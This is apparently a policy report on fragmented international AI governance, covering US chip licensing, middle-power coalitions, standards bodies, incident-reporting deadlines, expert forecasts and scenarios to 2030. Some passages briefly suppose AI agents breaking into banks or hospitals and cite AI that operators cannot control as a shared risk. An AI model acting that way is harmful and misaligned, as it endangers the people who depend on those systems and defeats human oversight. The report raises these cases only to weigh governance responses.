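The license list includes Indonesia and Brazil, which joined WAICO, but it doesn't look like a punishment for joining, because it also includes Singapore and Thailand, which didn't sign the treaty. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation told the Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that officials chose places where they knew of smuggling routes or large-scale renting to Chinese developers. Thailand, for example, hosted servers that the Chinese company Moonshot used to train Kimi K3, according to the White House.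 Fedasiuk was less sure about Brazil, but pointed to its weak rules on disclosing who owns a company.

The UAE has made the clearest bargain, giving up some of its freedom to choose suppliers in return for a great deal of computing power. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In 2025, Washington and Abu Dhabi agreed to build one of the world's largest AI campuses in the UAE. But under the November rule, the UAE still needs licenses for companies that Washington hasn't approved in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

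Singapore signed up with Washington but has still used Chinese technology. In late 2025 its national AI program built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's open model Qwen, after earlier work with Meta's Llama.

Indonesia and Brazil have kept more of their options open than India has, but they have less computing power. They could play the suppliers off against each other by buying Chinese chips when American licenses are slow to arrive. For now this works badly, because Huawei can hardly meet demand in China. If Chinese chip exports grow before 2030, they will gain bargaining power faster than India, because they have no border dispute with China to stop them from buying.

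### Could the middle powers act together?

The five states in the table have almost two billion people between them. Some politicians and researchers want countries like these to pool their influence. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should act together because those not at the table are on the menu. Perrigo found similar worries in New Delhi, where delegates discussed how far they could depend on the United States after Trump threatened to take Greenland.

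A coalition could take several forms. In late 2025 a group of researchers that included Yoshua Bengio proposed that capable democracies pool money, computing power and staff to develop advanced AI together. A looser group could act as a buyers' club, in which governments agree on what to ask of any developer that wants to sell to them. In the least demanding version, members would only share test results and incident reports.

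Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that any of this gives middle powers much influence over advanced AI. He told Perrigo that developers build the leading systems in the United States and "a little bit in China," so nothing forces those two countries to consult the rest. He is right about limiting how companies train models, since a joint project would start far behind and still buy most of its chips from Nvidia. His argument is weaker for how companies sell and run models, because each government controls its own market and can see accidents that happen there.

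Members would also be tempted to leave. Suppose the five states refuse to approve a model until its developer shares safety tests with all of them, and getting the tests would be worth 3 points to each state. The developer offers early access, worth 4 points, to whichever state drops out first. Each state would rather be first than wait, and once one leaves, the rest have less bargaining power. The developer may need to make only one or two such offers, and would give up less that way than by sharing the tests with all five.

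The states could protect themselves with a rule borrowed from trade agreements. Each would refuse any deal unless the developer offered the same terms to all the others, so that a side deal would cost the developer five times as much. This would work with a company that mainly wants customers, but not with Washington, which can offer one member chip licenses or lower tariffs that a developer has no power to extend to the rest.

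The United States already treats these states very differently under the chip rule, and India may attract data centers that can no longer get chips in Malaysia or Indonesia. A joint protest against the rule would therefore have to start without India, the largest of the five.

Kratsios made these governments a different offer in New Delhi. He said complete technological independence was unrealistic for any country, but American companies could build AI infrastructure that the buyer would own: "They build it; it's yours." He is right about independence, but owning a data center doesn't guarantee new chips for it or continued access to an American model, as foreign users of Anthropic's models found in June.

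In *The Politics of Inevitability*, Emrys Schoemaker (2026) of the Geneva Graduate Institute objects that competing plans for governing AI make smaller states believe their only freedom is to choose somebody else's plan. Schoemaker describes how, within two weeks in July, governments heard proposals from the UN, from China and from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted an industry-funded American body to vet advanced models. Pax Silica was already recruiting. India has shown that a large state can take parts of several plans. A country with ten million people and no data centers would find this much harder, and would gain more from a coalition than India would.

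BRICS can't be that coalition, because China is in it. India, Brazil and South Africa have had their own forum, without the US or China, since 2003, but Brazil and South Africa have joined WAICO and India has joined Pax Silica. The three could still use the forum for modest work, such as testing models in their own languages or collecting incident reports in one format. Singapore, which belongs to the international network that compares testing methods, could supply much of the technical knowledge. A common format would also make India's planned incident database useful abroad, and India could offer it without asking the US or China for permission.

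## Is AI governance fragmenting, and does it matter?

Governments increasingly describe the benefits and dangers of AI in similar words, but they are joining different institutions and giving those words different legal force. How much harm this does depends on the task. Kenya and Canada can, without much trouble, have different rules for software that reads X-rays. But if an AI agent breaks into hospitals in both countries, someone has to connect the two cases quickly, and no international body has that job.

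### What did researchers find in 1,041 documents?

The AI and Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO) at the University of Cambridge looked for fragmentation in 1,041 policy documents across two studies. *Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2024) covered 714 documents from 2016 to March 2024: 363 from the OECD, 145 from NATO, 143 from the World Trade Organization and 63 from the UN. *Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), by the same researchers, added 327 from the African Union, ASEAN, APEC and the G20. In both studies, a language model provisionally sorted the texts into themes, people reviewed the results, and the team mapped how the themes were connected.

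They found convergence, with all four forums in the second round giving priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality, climate and the digital economy. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) counts nine bodies in the whole project but names eight. It argues that different rules often serve the same purpose, which Turobov calls functional equivalence. On transparency, for example, APEC's members want officials to decide beforehand whether AI should be used, ASEAN wants people to know when AI has affected a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turobov thinks each approach lets people examine, contest and correct what a machine decides.

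That claim is about results, but the study coded only texts. Telling an applicant that AI helped to refuse a loan, for example, doesn't give them anyone to appeal to. Coding by theme can also count a dispute as agreement. The African Union wants sovereignty over its members' data, while APEC wants data to cross borders freely. Both positions fit under the theme of the digital economy, but a company that has to keep data in one country can't also pool it with data from elsewhere.

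Documents from international bodies are also a poor place to look for disagreement, because these bodies mostly publish what all their members can accept. More than a third of the documents studied came from the OECD. The ten shared themes don't include model testing, incident reporting or military use, and the documents stop in 2024, before Trump's return to office, Pax Silica and WAICO. AIxGEO also exists partly to challenge the idea of an AI arms race, which suggests its researchers hoped to find agreement but doesn't make their findings wrong.

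The United States and China have agreed on paper before while remaining in conflict. In 2024 they supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, but American limits on chip sales to China stayed in force. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) report in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* that an earlier study of 84 ethics guidelines found that the guidelines appeared to agree on a few principles but differed widely on what those principles meant.

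### Where do the divisions show?

National plans look more divided. J.P. Singh of George Mason University leads a team that has compared the AI strategies of more than 70 countries using topic modeling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. In *AI's shadow global governance*, published in Arab News, he writes that EU countries form one cluster and Latin American countries another, but neither the United States nor China clusters with any other state. Most multilateral organizations don't cluster with countries either, which is another reason not to treat their documents as a guide to what governments intend.

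Institutions are dividing as well. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, maps international AI bodies from 2015 to 2024 and finds that they partly overlap and have no central regulator. Guey and colleagues rate 15 bodies and agreements from 0 to 1 on sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety, then add the first three scores and subtract the other two. The EU's AI Act gets −2, the G7's code −1.5, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and WAICO +2. They conclude that a second pole is forming around China.

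The scoring partly produces that result. Because it subtracts safety from development, a body that embraced all five aims would score +1 and appear to lean toward Beijing. WAICO's score is also based on statements made before it existed. The finding about membership is more solid. Four of the eight Western-led entries admit only members with shared values, whereas China designed WAICO to be open to any state.

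Some researchers think the technology itself is splitting. Lin Jingyu, Hua Pei and Ying Guang-Guo of South China Normal University compared American, Chinese and European policy with 13 AI models, chip supply, patents and nearly 500,000 research papers. They expect the three systems to keep diverging, because a chip plant takes three to five years to build and a research culture takes decades, according to ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge*. Their scenarios for the future are incompatible systems, managed competition with a few common standards, and hurried cooperation forced by an accident.

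Their evidence for different priorities is reasonable, but their evidence for incompatible models is weak. On their combined benchmark score, GPT-4 got 95, China's Qwen2.5 got 90 and France's Mistral Large 2 got 89. These models are now badly out of date, and similar scores don't show whether the products can work together. Singapore's language project switched from an American model to a Chinese one in 2025, which would have been very hard if the two were incompatible. Chips are more likely to cause a lasting split, because they tie engineers to one company's software.

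### Do the powers agree on the worst dangers?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article reposted by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that governments see some of the same dangers in AI. Drawing on a report by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, it lists four that recur in American, Chinese, European and other policies: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI that its operators can't control. It also finds that governments increasingly agree on how to respond. They want to identify the largest models by the computing used to train them, test those models before release, and be told promptly about serious incidents.

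The agreement on dangers is real but probably extends to only three of the four. November's Paris Call and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, both cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control but leave out manipulation. The EU's code of practice includes all four.

Regulators agree less on thresholds than the article suggests. South Korea uses about 10²⁶ training calculations as a reference point, and a Chinese standards committee, TC260, has a special tier near the same level. But the EU presumes that a model is risky if its training used at least 10²⁵. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would face the EU's strictest duties but not California's, which begin at 10²⁶.

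The texts also differ greatly in legal force. South Korea has a law, TC260's framework is guidance, and the bill in the US Congress was a discussion draft in June. Trump's executive order that month asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It is fair to count all of these as convergence in what officials worry about, but they are much weaker evidence of convergence in what developers have to do.

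Governments with different AI rules can still cooperate on worries they share. *How national narratives drive AI policy* (2026) traces the differences between American, Chinese and European rules to deep beliefs about national identity and the role of government, and suggests cooperating in narrow technical areas instead of waiting for those beliefs to change. One such area is testing whether AI models would help someone make a bioweapon, because officials can compare these tests without agreeing on free speech or industrial policy.

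### Are technical standards splitting?

If rivalry were fragmenting AI governance everywhere, the effects should be visible in the bodies where engineers agree on definitions and methods. Two of the most important are the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and SC 42, the joint AI committee of the standards organizations ISO and IEC.

The ITU split badly over a treaty in 2012, but its conference in Doha in November 2026 went smoothly. Its American secretary-general won a second term with 164 of 173 votes, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). Seizo Onoe of Japan stayed on as head of the standards bureau, and the United States, China and India all won seats on the governing council (*ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026), from the same outlet). The 179 states present agreed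 by consensus to support the development of international AI standards, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). The United States did not block the agreement, although Trump had attacked global regulation of AI about a week before the conference ended.

SC 42 has members from 59 countries, including the United States and China. The American standards institute, ANSI, took on the secretariat when the committee began in 2017, and the first full meeting was in Beijing. The secretariat gives ANSI some influence over the agenda, but each country has one vote.

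These committees have not split, but they don't write most of the standards. A British database listed 254 AI standards, finished or in progress, in early 2025. SC 42 was responsible for 29, the most of any body (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025, *Network architecture for global AI policy*). European committees are writing their own for the AI Act, TC260 writes China's, and WAICO also plans to work on standards.

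What a standard covers probably matters more than who chairs the committee that writes it. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organization should manage its AI work. A company could be certified under it and still release a model that helps people make weapons. Methods for measuring dangerous abilities are being developed outside SC 42, mainly in the network of national institutes, which China hasn't joined. Countries therefore still share standards for vocabulary and management, but they risk adopting different versions of the tests that matter most for advanced AI.

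### One model in four markets

Suppose a large American developer wants to release a chatbot in the EU, China, California and India in December 2026. The chatbot also makes images and was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes the EU, the United States and China as sharing the broad goal of balancing innovation against risk but designing their rules very differently. The developer's main duties follow the same pattern.

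| | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Act | Generative AI measures of 2023; labeling rules of 2025 | SB 53 | Online platform rules of 2026; voluntary AI guidelines |
| Permission before release | No, but the developer must notify the Commission | Yes, in practice: a security assessment and registration | No | No |
| Tests | Severe risks, including cyberattacks and weapons | Mainly forbidden content | The developer publishes its own safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments | None required for dangerous abilities |
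| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code, depending on the harm | Within hours for serious cybersecurity incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 6 hours for cybersecurity incidents |
| Labels on AI images | Yes | Yes | Separate law, due to apply from August 2026 | Yes |

Some duties overlap across markets, and labelling AI-generated content is the easiest of these to meet. A developer can build in a hidden mark and a visible notice once, then adjust the details for each market. The EU and California also ask developers about much the same dangers, so one set of tests of a model's hacking and weapons skills should largely satisfy both.

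Developers' duties to report incidents differ by jurisdiction. Suppose an AI model acting as an agent breaks into a bank with branches in India, China, the EU and the US, and the developer finds out at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The report to India's cybersecurity agency is due by 3 p.m. China's regulator may also want one that day, while the EU's code would allow until Saturday. California might not require a report at all, because its definition of an incident centers on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will add a 72-hour deadline. The developer can meet all the deadlines by working to the shortest, so the differences mostly add legal work and paperwork.

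**Conflicting duties.** China requires generated content to agree with Communist Party doctrine, as Kerry and colleagues note. A developer could not expect people elsewhere to accept such content, so it would need a separate version for China, which is expensive but legal. Security rules create the real contradictions. A 2021 Chinese rule forbids passing unpublished software flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. If the agent had used an unpublished flaw discovered in China, a full report to Brussels could break Chinese law. American export controls can also stop a release that every other government would permit, as happened with two Anthropic models in June.

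Few developers are subject to all of these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and this separation of the markets makes much of the conflict between the rules hard to see.

### Would one central body be better?

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp drew on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions to set out the advantages and disadvantages of a central AI body. The examples in the table are more recent than the paper.

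| Criterion | Effect on the case for a central body | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For: one body has more authority over states and companies | No existing body can make a developer do anything worldwide |
| Efficiency and participation | For: less duplicated work and fewer meetings | A small ministry can't send experts to ten forums |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against: a central body adapts slowly, and its failure affects everything | Talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 |
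| Breadth or depth | Against: strict rules put members off | The New Delhi Declaration has about 90 signatories and asks little of them |
| Forum shopping | Either: states can escape rules, or get around a blocked forum | The 20 countries behind the Call for Control did not wait for the United States or China |
| Coordination | Either: a central body can settle conflicts, but separate ones may organize themselves | The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI joined forces in 2024 |

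Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a good central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) considers a framework convention as a middle course. States would agree on a general treaty and could add stricter protocols later, as they did for the ozone layer.

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, think consolidation is premature and prefer a network of networks. They argue that AI changes too fast for one organization, and that many forums can try things in parallel, so that some succeed when others stall. They point out that the G20 took its AI principles from the OECD, and that those principles began as work in the G7. Later the G7 wrote a code of conduct for developers, and the OECD built a system for reporting on it.

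This works well for spreading ideas. It is less convincing as insurance, because a second forum is a backup only if it can do the same job as the first, and even ten bodies without inspectors can't do the job of one that has them. The example also began among allies, in February 2025, the same week the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's text.

CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is more resigned, arguing that global governance is no longer the goal and that the decisions that affect people will come from the banks, hospitals and city governments that use AI. That is sensible advice for a company choosing software for loan decisions. But the article explicitly limits itself to AI's adoption, as opposed to chips and data centers, and it offers little help with a model that attacks computers abroad. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) similarly argues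 that overlapping institutions describe the governance of commercial AI fairly well, but that the strategic contest over the most powerful systems falls outside them.

**Moving to lenient places.** Even Kerry and colleagues warn that divergent rules let companies play one jurisdiction against another. EU law limits this, since a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai must still follow it if it keeps its French customers. But the developer can move training and internal tests more easily, and one that gives its model away doesn't need customers in a strict country. Common rules for training and internal testing would help. They would have to cover the places with very large data centers, which are still fairly few.

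Governments may also weaken their own AI rules for fear of falling behind other states. A deal that the United States and China could both verify would ease that fear with or without a central body, so the number of institutions matters little to this problem.

**Excluding poorer states.** Fragmentation makes it harder for poorer countries to help write the rules. About two thirds of the UN's members have no seat on SC 42, and Guey and colleagues found that six of the eight Western-led entries put no emphasis on closing the global gap in AI. A single open body would be cheaper to attend, though a vote would be of limited use to countries whose ministries have no engineers. Fragmentation sometimes helps these countries as customers, because competition brings them more offers. In 2024 the United States announced $100 million for AI access and skills abroad, mostly from companies, while China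 was proposing its own training plan.

### Which tasks need one common body most?

Incident response has the greatest need for a common office. In the bank example, up to four authorities would receive separate reports in different formats, and none would have a duty to tell the others or a fifth country that was about to suffer the same attack. A common office could do a lot with a small staff, a standard form and an up-to-date contact list. It wouldn't need to see model weights or assign blame.

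The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a good precedent. Governments negotiated it in only five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it on the first day. Under the convention, the International Atomic Energy Agency passes on warnings of accidents. AI incidents are harder to define than radiation leaks, and companies will usually know about them before governments do. But most countries would gain from an office that passed on warnings of AI incidents, even if the United States and China kept their own channel for the most sensitive cases.

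Measuring dangerous abilities is the next most important task to share. If American and Chinese testers use different methods, each side can honestly report that its own models are safe and the other's are not. Common methods don't require a new organization, because the network of institutes could publish its methods and invite Chinese laboratories to run the same tests, or SC 42 could turn the methods into a standard once they are stable.

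Verification would need a single set of inspectors whom both leading powers trusted, but only once there was a limit to verify. Scientific assessment can manage with two or three panels, since a second opinion is useful when the evidence changes this fast. Sharing access probably works best with many providers, because a country that can get chips, models or training from several of them can more easily refuse bad terms.

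## What could AI governance look like by 2030?

Most of the foreign policy experts in a 2026 survey expect AI governance to stay divided into the 2030s, and forecasters see little chance of a US-China agreement to limit advanced AI before 2029. Governments could still split into two blocs, organize around a deal between Washington and Beijing, carry on with many overlapping bodies, or found a new institution after a disaster. Anyone who wants a new institution working by 2030 would have to start soon, because even modest ones have taken more than a year to build.

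### What do experts and forecasters expect?

*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports on a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) survey that collected 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026, though only 237 people answered every section. Respondents used a slider to show how coherent they expect international AI governance to be in 2035, from each major country running its own competing framework to all of them following common rules with enforcement. The average answer was 32, where 100 is fully coherent, and more than 80% of respondents chose a number below 50. They disagreed much more about who will be able to build advanced AI, with 46% leaning toward two or three actors and 54% toward dozens.

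In its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, CFR asked respondents who would most likely have driven a binding multilateral framework if one emerged by 2035. More people chose a US-China agreement than any other option, including the EU, a UN-led process, and the United States with its close partners. This doesn't show that they expected such an agreement, because even someone who thought a binding framework was almost impossible had to pick an answer. The write-up also gives no percentage for the winning choice. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call the same deal "a dim prospect" that would leave out most of the world. CFR also asked directly how likely a treaty with verification is by 2035. The answers to that question would be more useful here, but neither article discusses them.

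More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. They rated each event separately rather than choosing between them, so this result does not establish the shorter article's finding that an accident is the most likely trigger for change.

The sample is also narrow. CFR recruited from its own members and a network of partner institutes, and doesn't claim that the results represent anyone else. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America, under 1% were in South and Southeast Asia, and 41% were at least 65 years old. Only 32% of the oldest group expected advanced AI to stay concentrated, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. The survey closed before the Hugging Face attack, the founding of WAICO and the September summit.

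In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organization, describe eight scenarios, which they drafted after reviewing the literature and revised after 26 interviews. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, is possible and will transform the world. Each scenario has either one leading developer or several, and one of four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain it, both lose it, or development stops.

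Three of these scenarios directly involve international institutions. In one, the United States and Europe align their rules and keep chips from their rivals. In "Cold War 2," the United States and China build roughly equal AGI and try to tie other countries to their own systems. In "The Corked Bottle," an accident leads to a treaty with international monitoring of data centers, but both powers then get around it.

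RAND chose its scenarios for their impact rather than their likelihood, and gives no probabilities. It also says that its interviewees, mostly AI experts, may have tilted the scenarios toward technical matters. A bigger problem for this subject is that RAND defines the outcomes by what happens to American power. It considered another outcome, in which the United States and China both gain at everyone else's expense, but merged it into the others, even though it is probably the one Europe and India should worry about most. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* gives that outcome more attention. Its five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and one of its concerns is that the owners of large data centers could threaten the EU's sovereignty.

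Probabilities come mainly from Metaculus, a website where users estimate the chances of future events, and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters," people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Event | Forecast | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| US and China agree to limit the development of advanced AI before 2029 | 9% | Metaculus, 144 forecasters, June 2026 |
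| US and China are both party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 16% by 2030, 25% by 2035 | Metaculus, 22 forecasters, August 2025 |
| A new international AI safety organization has at least three G7 members before 2029 | 35% | Metaculus, 86 forecasters, July 2026 |
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 |
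| Such an event happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050 at all | 25% (both groups) | Same |
| The US, Britain or the EU restricts the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030 | 50% (both groups) | Same |

These numbers are rough. The treaty forecast in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* comes from only 22 people. A month earlier, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) stood at 19% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. All the forecasts were made before the US-China dialogue.

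The probabilities also depend heavily on how the questions are worded. The 9% is for an agreement that limits development, which would go much further than the incident channel the two governments have announced. The 35% in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* is higher, but three G7 countries could found such a body without the United States, and China isn't in the G7. A small organization that grew out of the Call for Control might count.

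The experts' answers imply about a 15% chance of a major accident by 2031 (25% of 62%). This is only a guide, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the combined forecast.

### How long does an institution take to build?

METR, which tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that the best models can complete in half of their attempts, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and most estimates of the recent pace are close to a doubling every four months. The table compares both rates with the time governments took to get five institutions working.

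| Institution | Starting point | Working | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | April 1986 (Chernobyl) | October 1986 (in force) | 6 | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| WAICO | July 2025 | Not by early December 2026 | 16 so far | 5 times | 16 times |
| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | March 2026 (first meeting) | 18 | 6 times | 23 times |
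| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | October 2013 | January 2016 | 27 | 14 times | 108 times |
| IAEA | December 1953 | July 1957 | 44 | 78 times | 2,048 times |

The last figure is highly uncertain, because the recent pace may not last for 44 months and METR regards its own measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A model that can work for longer also isn't necessarily more dangerous. Still, if diplomats negotiate AI rules for as long as the IAEA's founders negotiated, the models will probably no longer resemble those that existed when the talks began.

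How long international agreements take to set up seems to depend more on how much governments give up than on how many take part. The UN panel needed the agreement of nearly 200 governments and still started within 18 months, because its experts only write reports and so don't threaten any government. WAICO's founders signed their treaty within a year. By contrast, the IAEA did not carry out its first inspection until 1962, more than eight years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency. The Chernobyl convention was quick because it covered one narrow task, both superpowers wanted it, and an existing agency could run it.

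If the institution proposed in the Call for Control took as long to set up as the IAEA did, it would open in May 2030, and any inspections would start later. That would also be far too slow to deal with a particular dangerous model, since Chinese developers are only about six months behind American ones. Only a timetable like the one after Chernobyl would come close to being fast enough.

### Two rival blocs

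This path could begin if the trade truce fails. Congress limits sales of chipmaking equipment, China cuts off rare earths, and Washington sends its partners the letter it has drafted, telling them to choose between Pax Silica and WAICO. Beijing then offers Chinese chips and its best models to WAICO members first. Ministries buy to different standards, engineers train on different hardware, and after a few years switching costs too much.

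The start of this sequence is easy to imagine. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects a "tit-for-tat, competitive dynamic" once the new Congress convenes, with China falling back on rare earth controls. China's commerce ministry has also threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule. It is less clear how the blocs would keep their members, since Kazakhstan belongs to both and about half of WAICO's known signatories have endorsed the same declaration on AI as the United States.

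India would be the largest obstacle to a clean split. If it had to choose, its need for American chips and its border dispute with China would push it toward the American bloc, but it would try very hard to avoid choosing. If it succeeded, smaller countries could more easily do the same. Europe would depend on the American bloc for chips and cloud services while keeping its own rules for the companies that supply them. Washington would find Europe a difficult partner, especially over ASML.

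Each bloc would govern access to its own chips, models and markets fairly strictly. Neither would have much control over an AI agent from one bloc that broke into a hospital's computers in the other, or over a dangerous model that anyone could download. In RAND's version of this world, both powers fear accidents but can hardly cooperate to prevent them. Pavel and colleagues suggest informal talks between experts outside government, of the kind that eased some earlier rivalries.

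An early sign would be Kazakhstan leaving one of the two groups under pressure, a WAICO standard that shut out American systems, or a canceled round of the US-China dialogue that neither side rescheduled.

### A US-China core that others join

The alternative to two blocs might start with a routine exchange, in which one government sends the other a warning through the incident channel and the warning turns out to be accurate. After several such warnings, the two governments could publish a shared definition of an incident. Their testers could then compare methods and try them on each other's finished models. Other countries could adopt the same reporting forms and tests because developers already use them. A few might also ask to receive the warnings.

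Specialists disagree about how much Washington and Beijing should try to agree on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the two countries to restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current safe uses alone. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, would settle for some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that even McGuire's goal treats a dialogue about risk as if it were an arms control negotiation.

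Limits on training would do more to reduce the danger if they held, but they need verification. The modest version is much closer to what Washington and Beijing have already announced. It could also cover loss of control, which the Center for American Progress (2026) urged the two governments to take up before their September talks. The two governments might later agree on which models to test. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose report GCSP discusses, thinks a threshold based on the computing power used in training could work internationally if governments revised it as algorithms improved.

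The European Commission could help a bilateral arrangement spread by adopting the American and Chinese definition of an incident for the reports that the AI Act already requires. India would be warier, because an agreement to keep the strongest models from everyone else would remind it of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it never signed. India would probably want guaranteed access to models, or a seat in the group that sets the thresholds, before it encouraged other developing countries to join.

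This path would cover incidents and testing, and perhaps eventually the size of training runs. It would do little about jobs, privacy or poorer countries' lack of computing power, and probably little about weapons. The first sign of progress would be a published definition of an incident. If the dialogue then continued through a serious trade dispute, that would be good evidence that both sides valued it for its own sake. A warning passed to a third country would show that the arrangement was starting to grow.

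### Overlapping bodies without a center

Governments could reach 2030 without making any of these choices. The United States would keep blocking strong mandates in the UN and the G20, China would build up WAICO, and the EU would enforce its own law. Each body would keep the tasks its members could agree on. The Carnegie Endowment judged in 2024 that some fragmentation was inevitable, partly because the United States, the EU and China had already shown in internet governance that they see the digital world differently.

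The summer of 2026 was a fair preview of AI governance in 2030. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), in about six weeks G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in Évian, France, all UN members were invited to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union held its own AI summit, and China prepared for its conference in Shanghai. A foreign ministry with one AI specialist would have struggled to follow these meetings, let alone influence them.

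Europe would have considerable influence in this world, because the AI Act would be one of the few sets of rules with real penalties. India would also do well, because it could get chips through an American program and training through a Chinese-backed one while chairing BRICS, as it more or less does now. Countries with less to offer would have to accept the terms they were given.

The bodies would cover scientific reports, labels on AI-generated images, company disclosures and some testing. They could not stop a dangerous training run, and warnings of incidents would reach some countries much later than others. Brandt and Segal's respondents expect markets and governments to adopt competing standards of safety and transparency for advanced models. That expectation fits this path and the rival blocs equally well.

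Practical agreements are a better sign that overlapping bodies are working than the number of meetings they hold. Examples would be the EU and Japan accepting each other's test results, WAICO signing a cooperation agreement with the UN, or the G20 approving one form for reporting incidents. The system is not improving if the bodies produce longer declarations each year while developers' duties stay the same.

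### A new institution after a serious incident

A disaster could produce the strongest institution of all, but only if several things go right afterwards. If an AI system disabled hospitals or power grids in several countries, investigators would have to obtain the evidence, and the governments involved would have to accept that it was an accident and not an attack. Leaders would then need a draft agreement while the public was still paying attention, and an organization that could carry it out until they set up a permanent one.

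Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey most often expected major harm to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. Either could easily look deliberate. Without a working communication channel between Washington and Beijing, such an accident could drive countries into rival blocs.

The new rules would probably cover the kind of failure that had just happened, and not much else. After Chernobyl, governments quickly agreed on warnings but took eight years to adopt a convention on the safety of power reactors. A disaster caused by AI agents might similarly lead to emergency warnings and compulsory tests for agents, while governments left dangerous biological knowledge and military systems for later. Monitoring could be another weakness. In the story "The Corked Bottle", it is too patchy to convince either power that the other is complying.

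European governments have prepared best for this path. Finland and Norway have sketched an institution, and France has brought together companies that promise access to their models. India could bring in many developing countries, particularly if the accident happened in India and Indian investigators had published good evidence. But it would resist any inspection system that exempted the United States and China.

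A national response would probably come first. The institute's experts see a 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU will restrict a model's first release by 2030. The American export controls on two Anthropic models in June didn't count because the models had already been released.

Some of the best signs would appear before any accident, such as governments agreeing on the threshold at which a model should trigger an emergency meeting, or rehearsing such a meeting. In the days after an accident, a joint American and Chinese statement about the cause would be a very good sign, and public accusations would be a very bad one.

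### What if progress speeds up, slows down or one country pulls far ahead?

None of these paths assumes a particular pace of AI progress, but each is sensitive to it.

| Path | Faster progress | Slower progress | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival blocs | Each side guards its chips and models more closely | Good models become cheap and countries mix suppliers | The leader's bloc attracts members; the other may resort to theft or sabotage |
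| US-China core | More reason to agree, less time to verify | Time to build verification, but less urgency | The leader sees little to gain from limits |
| Overlapping bodies | Standards and annual reports go out of date quickly | The bodies have time to test and link their rules | The leader's own laws matter more than any of the bodies |
| Institution after an incident | Serious accidents become likelier, and may be larger | Governments have longer to prepare a text | The leader can dictate terms, or others may suspect an attack |

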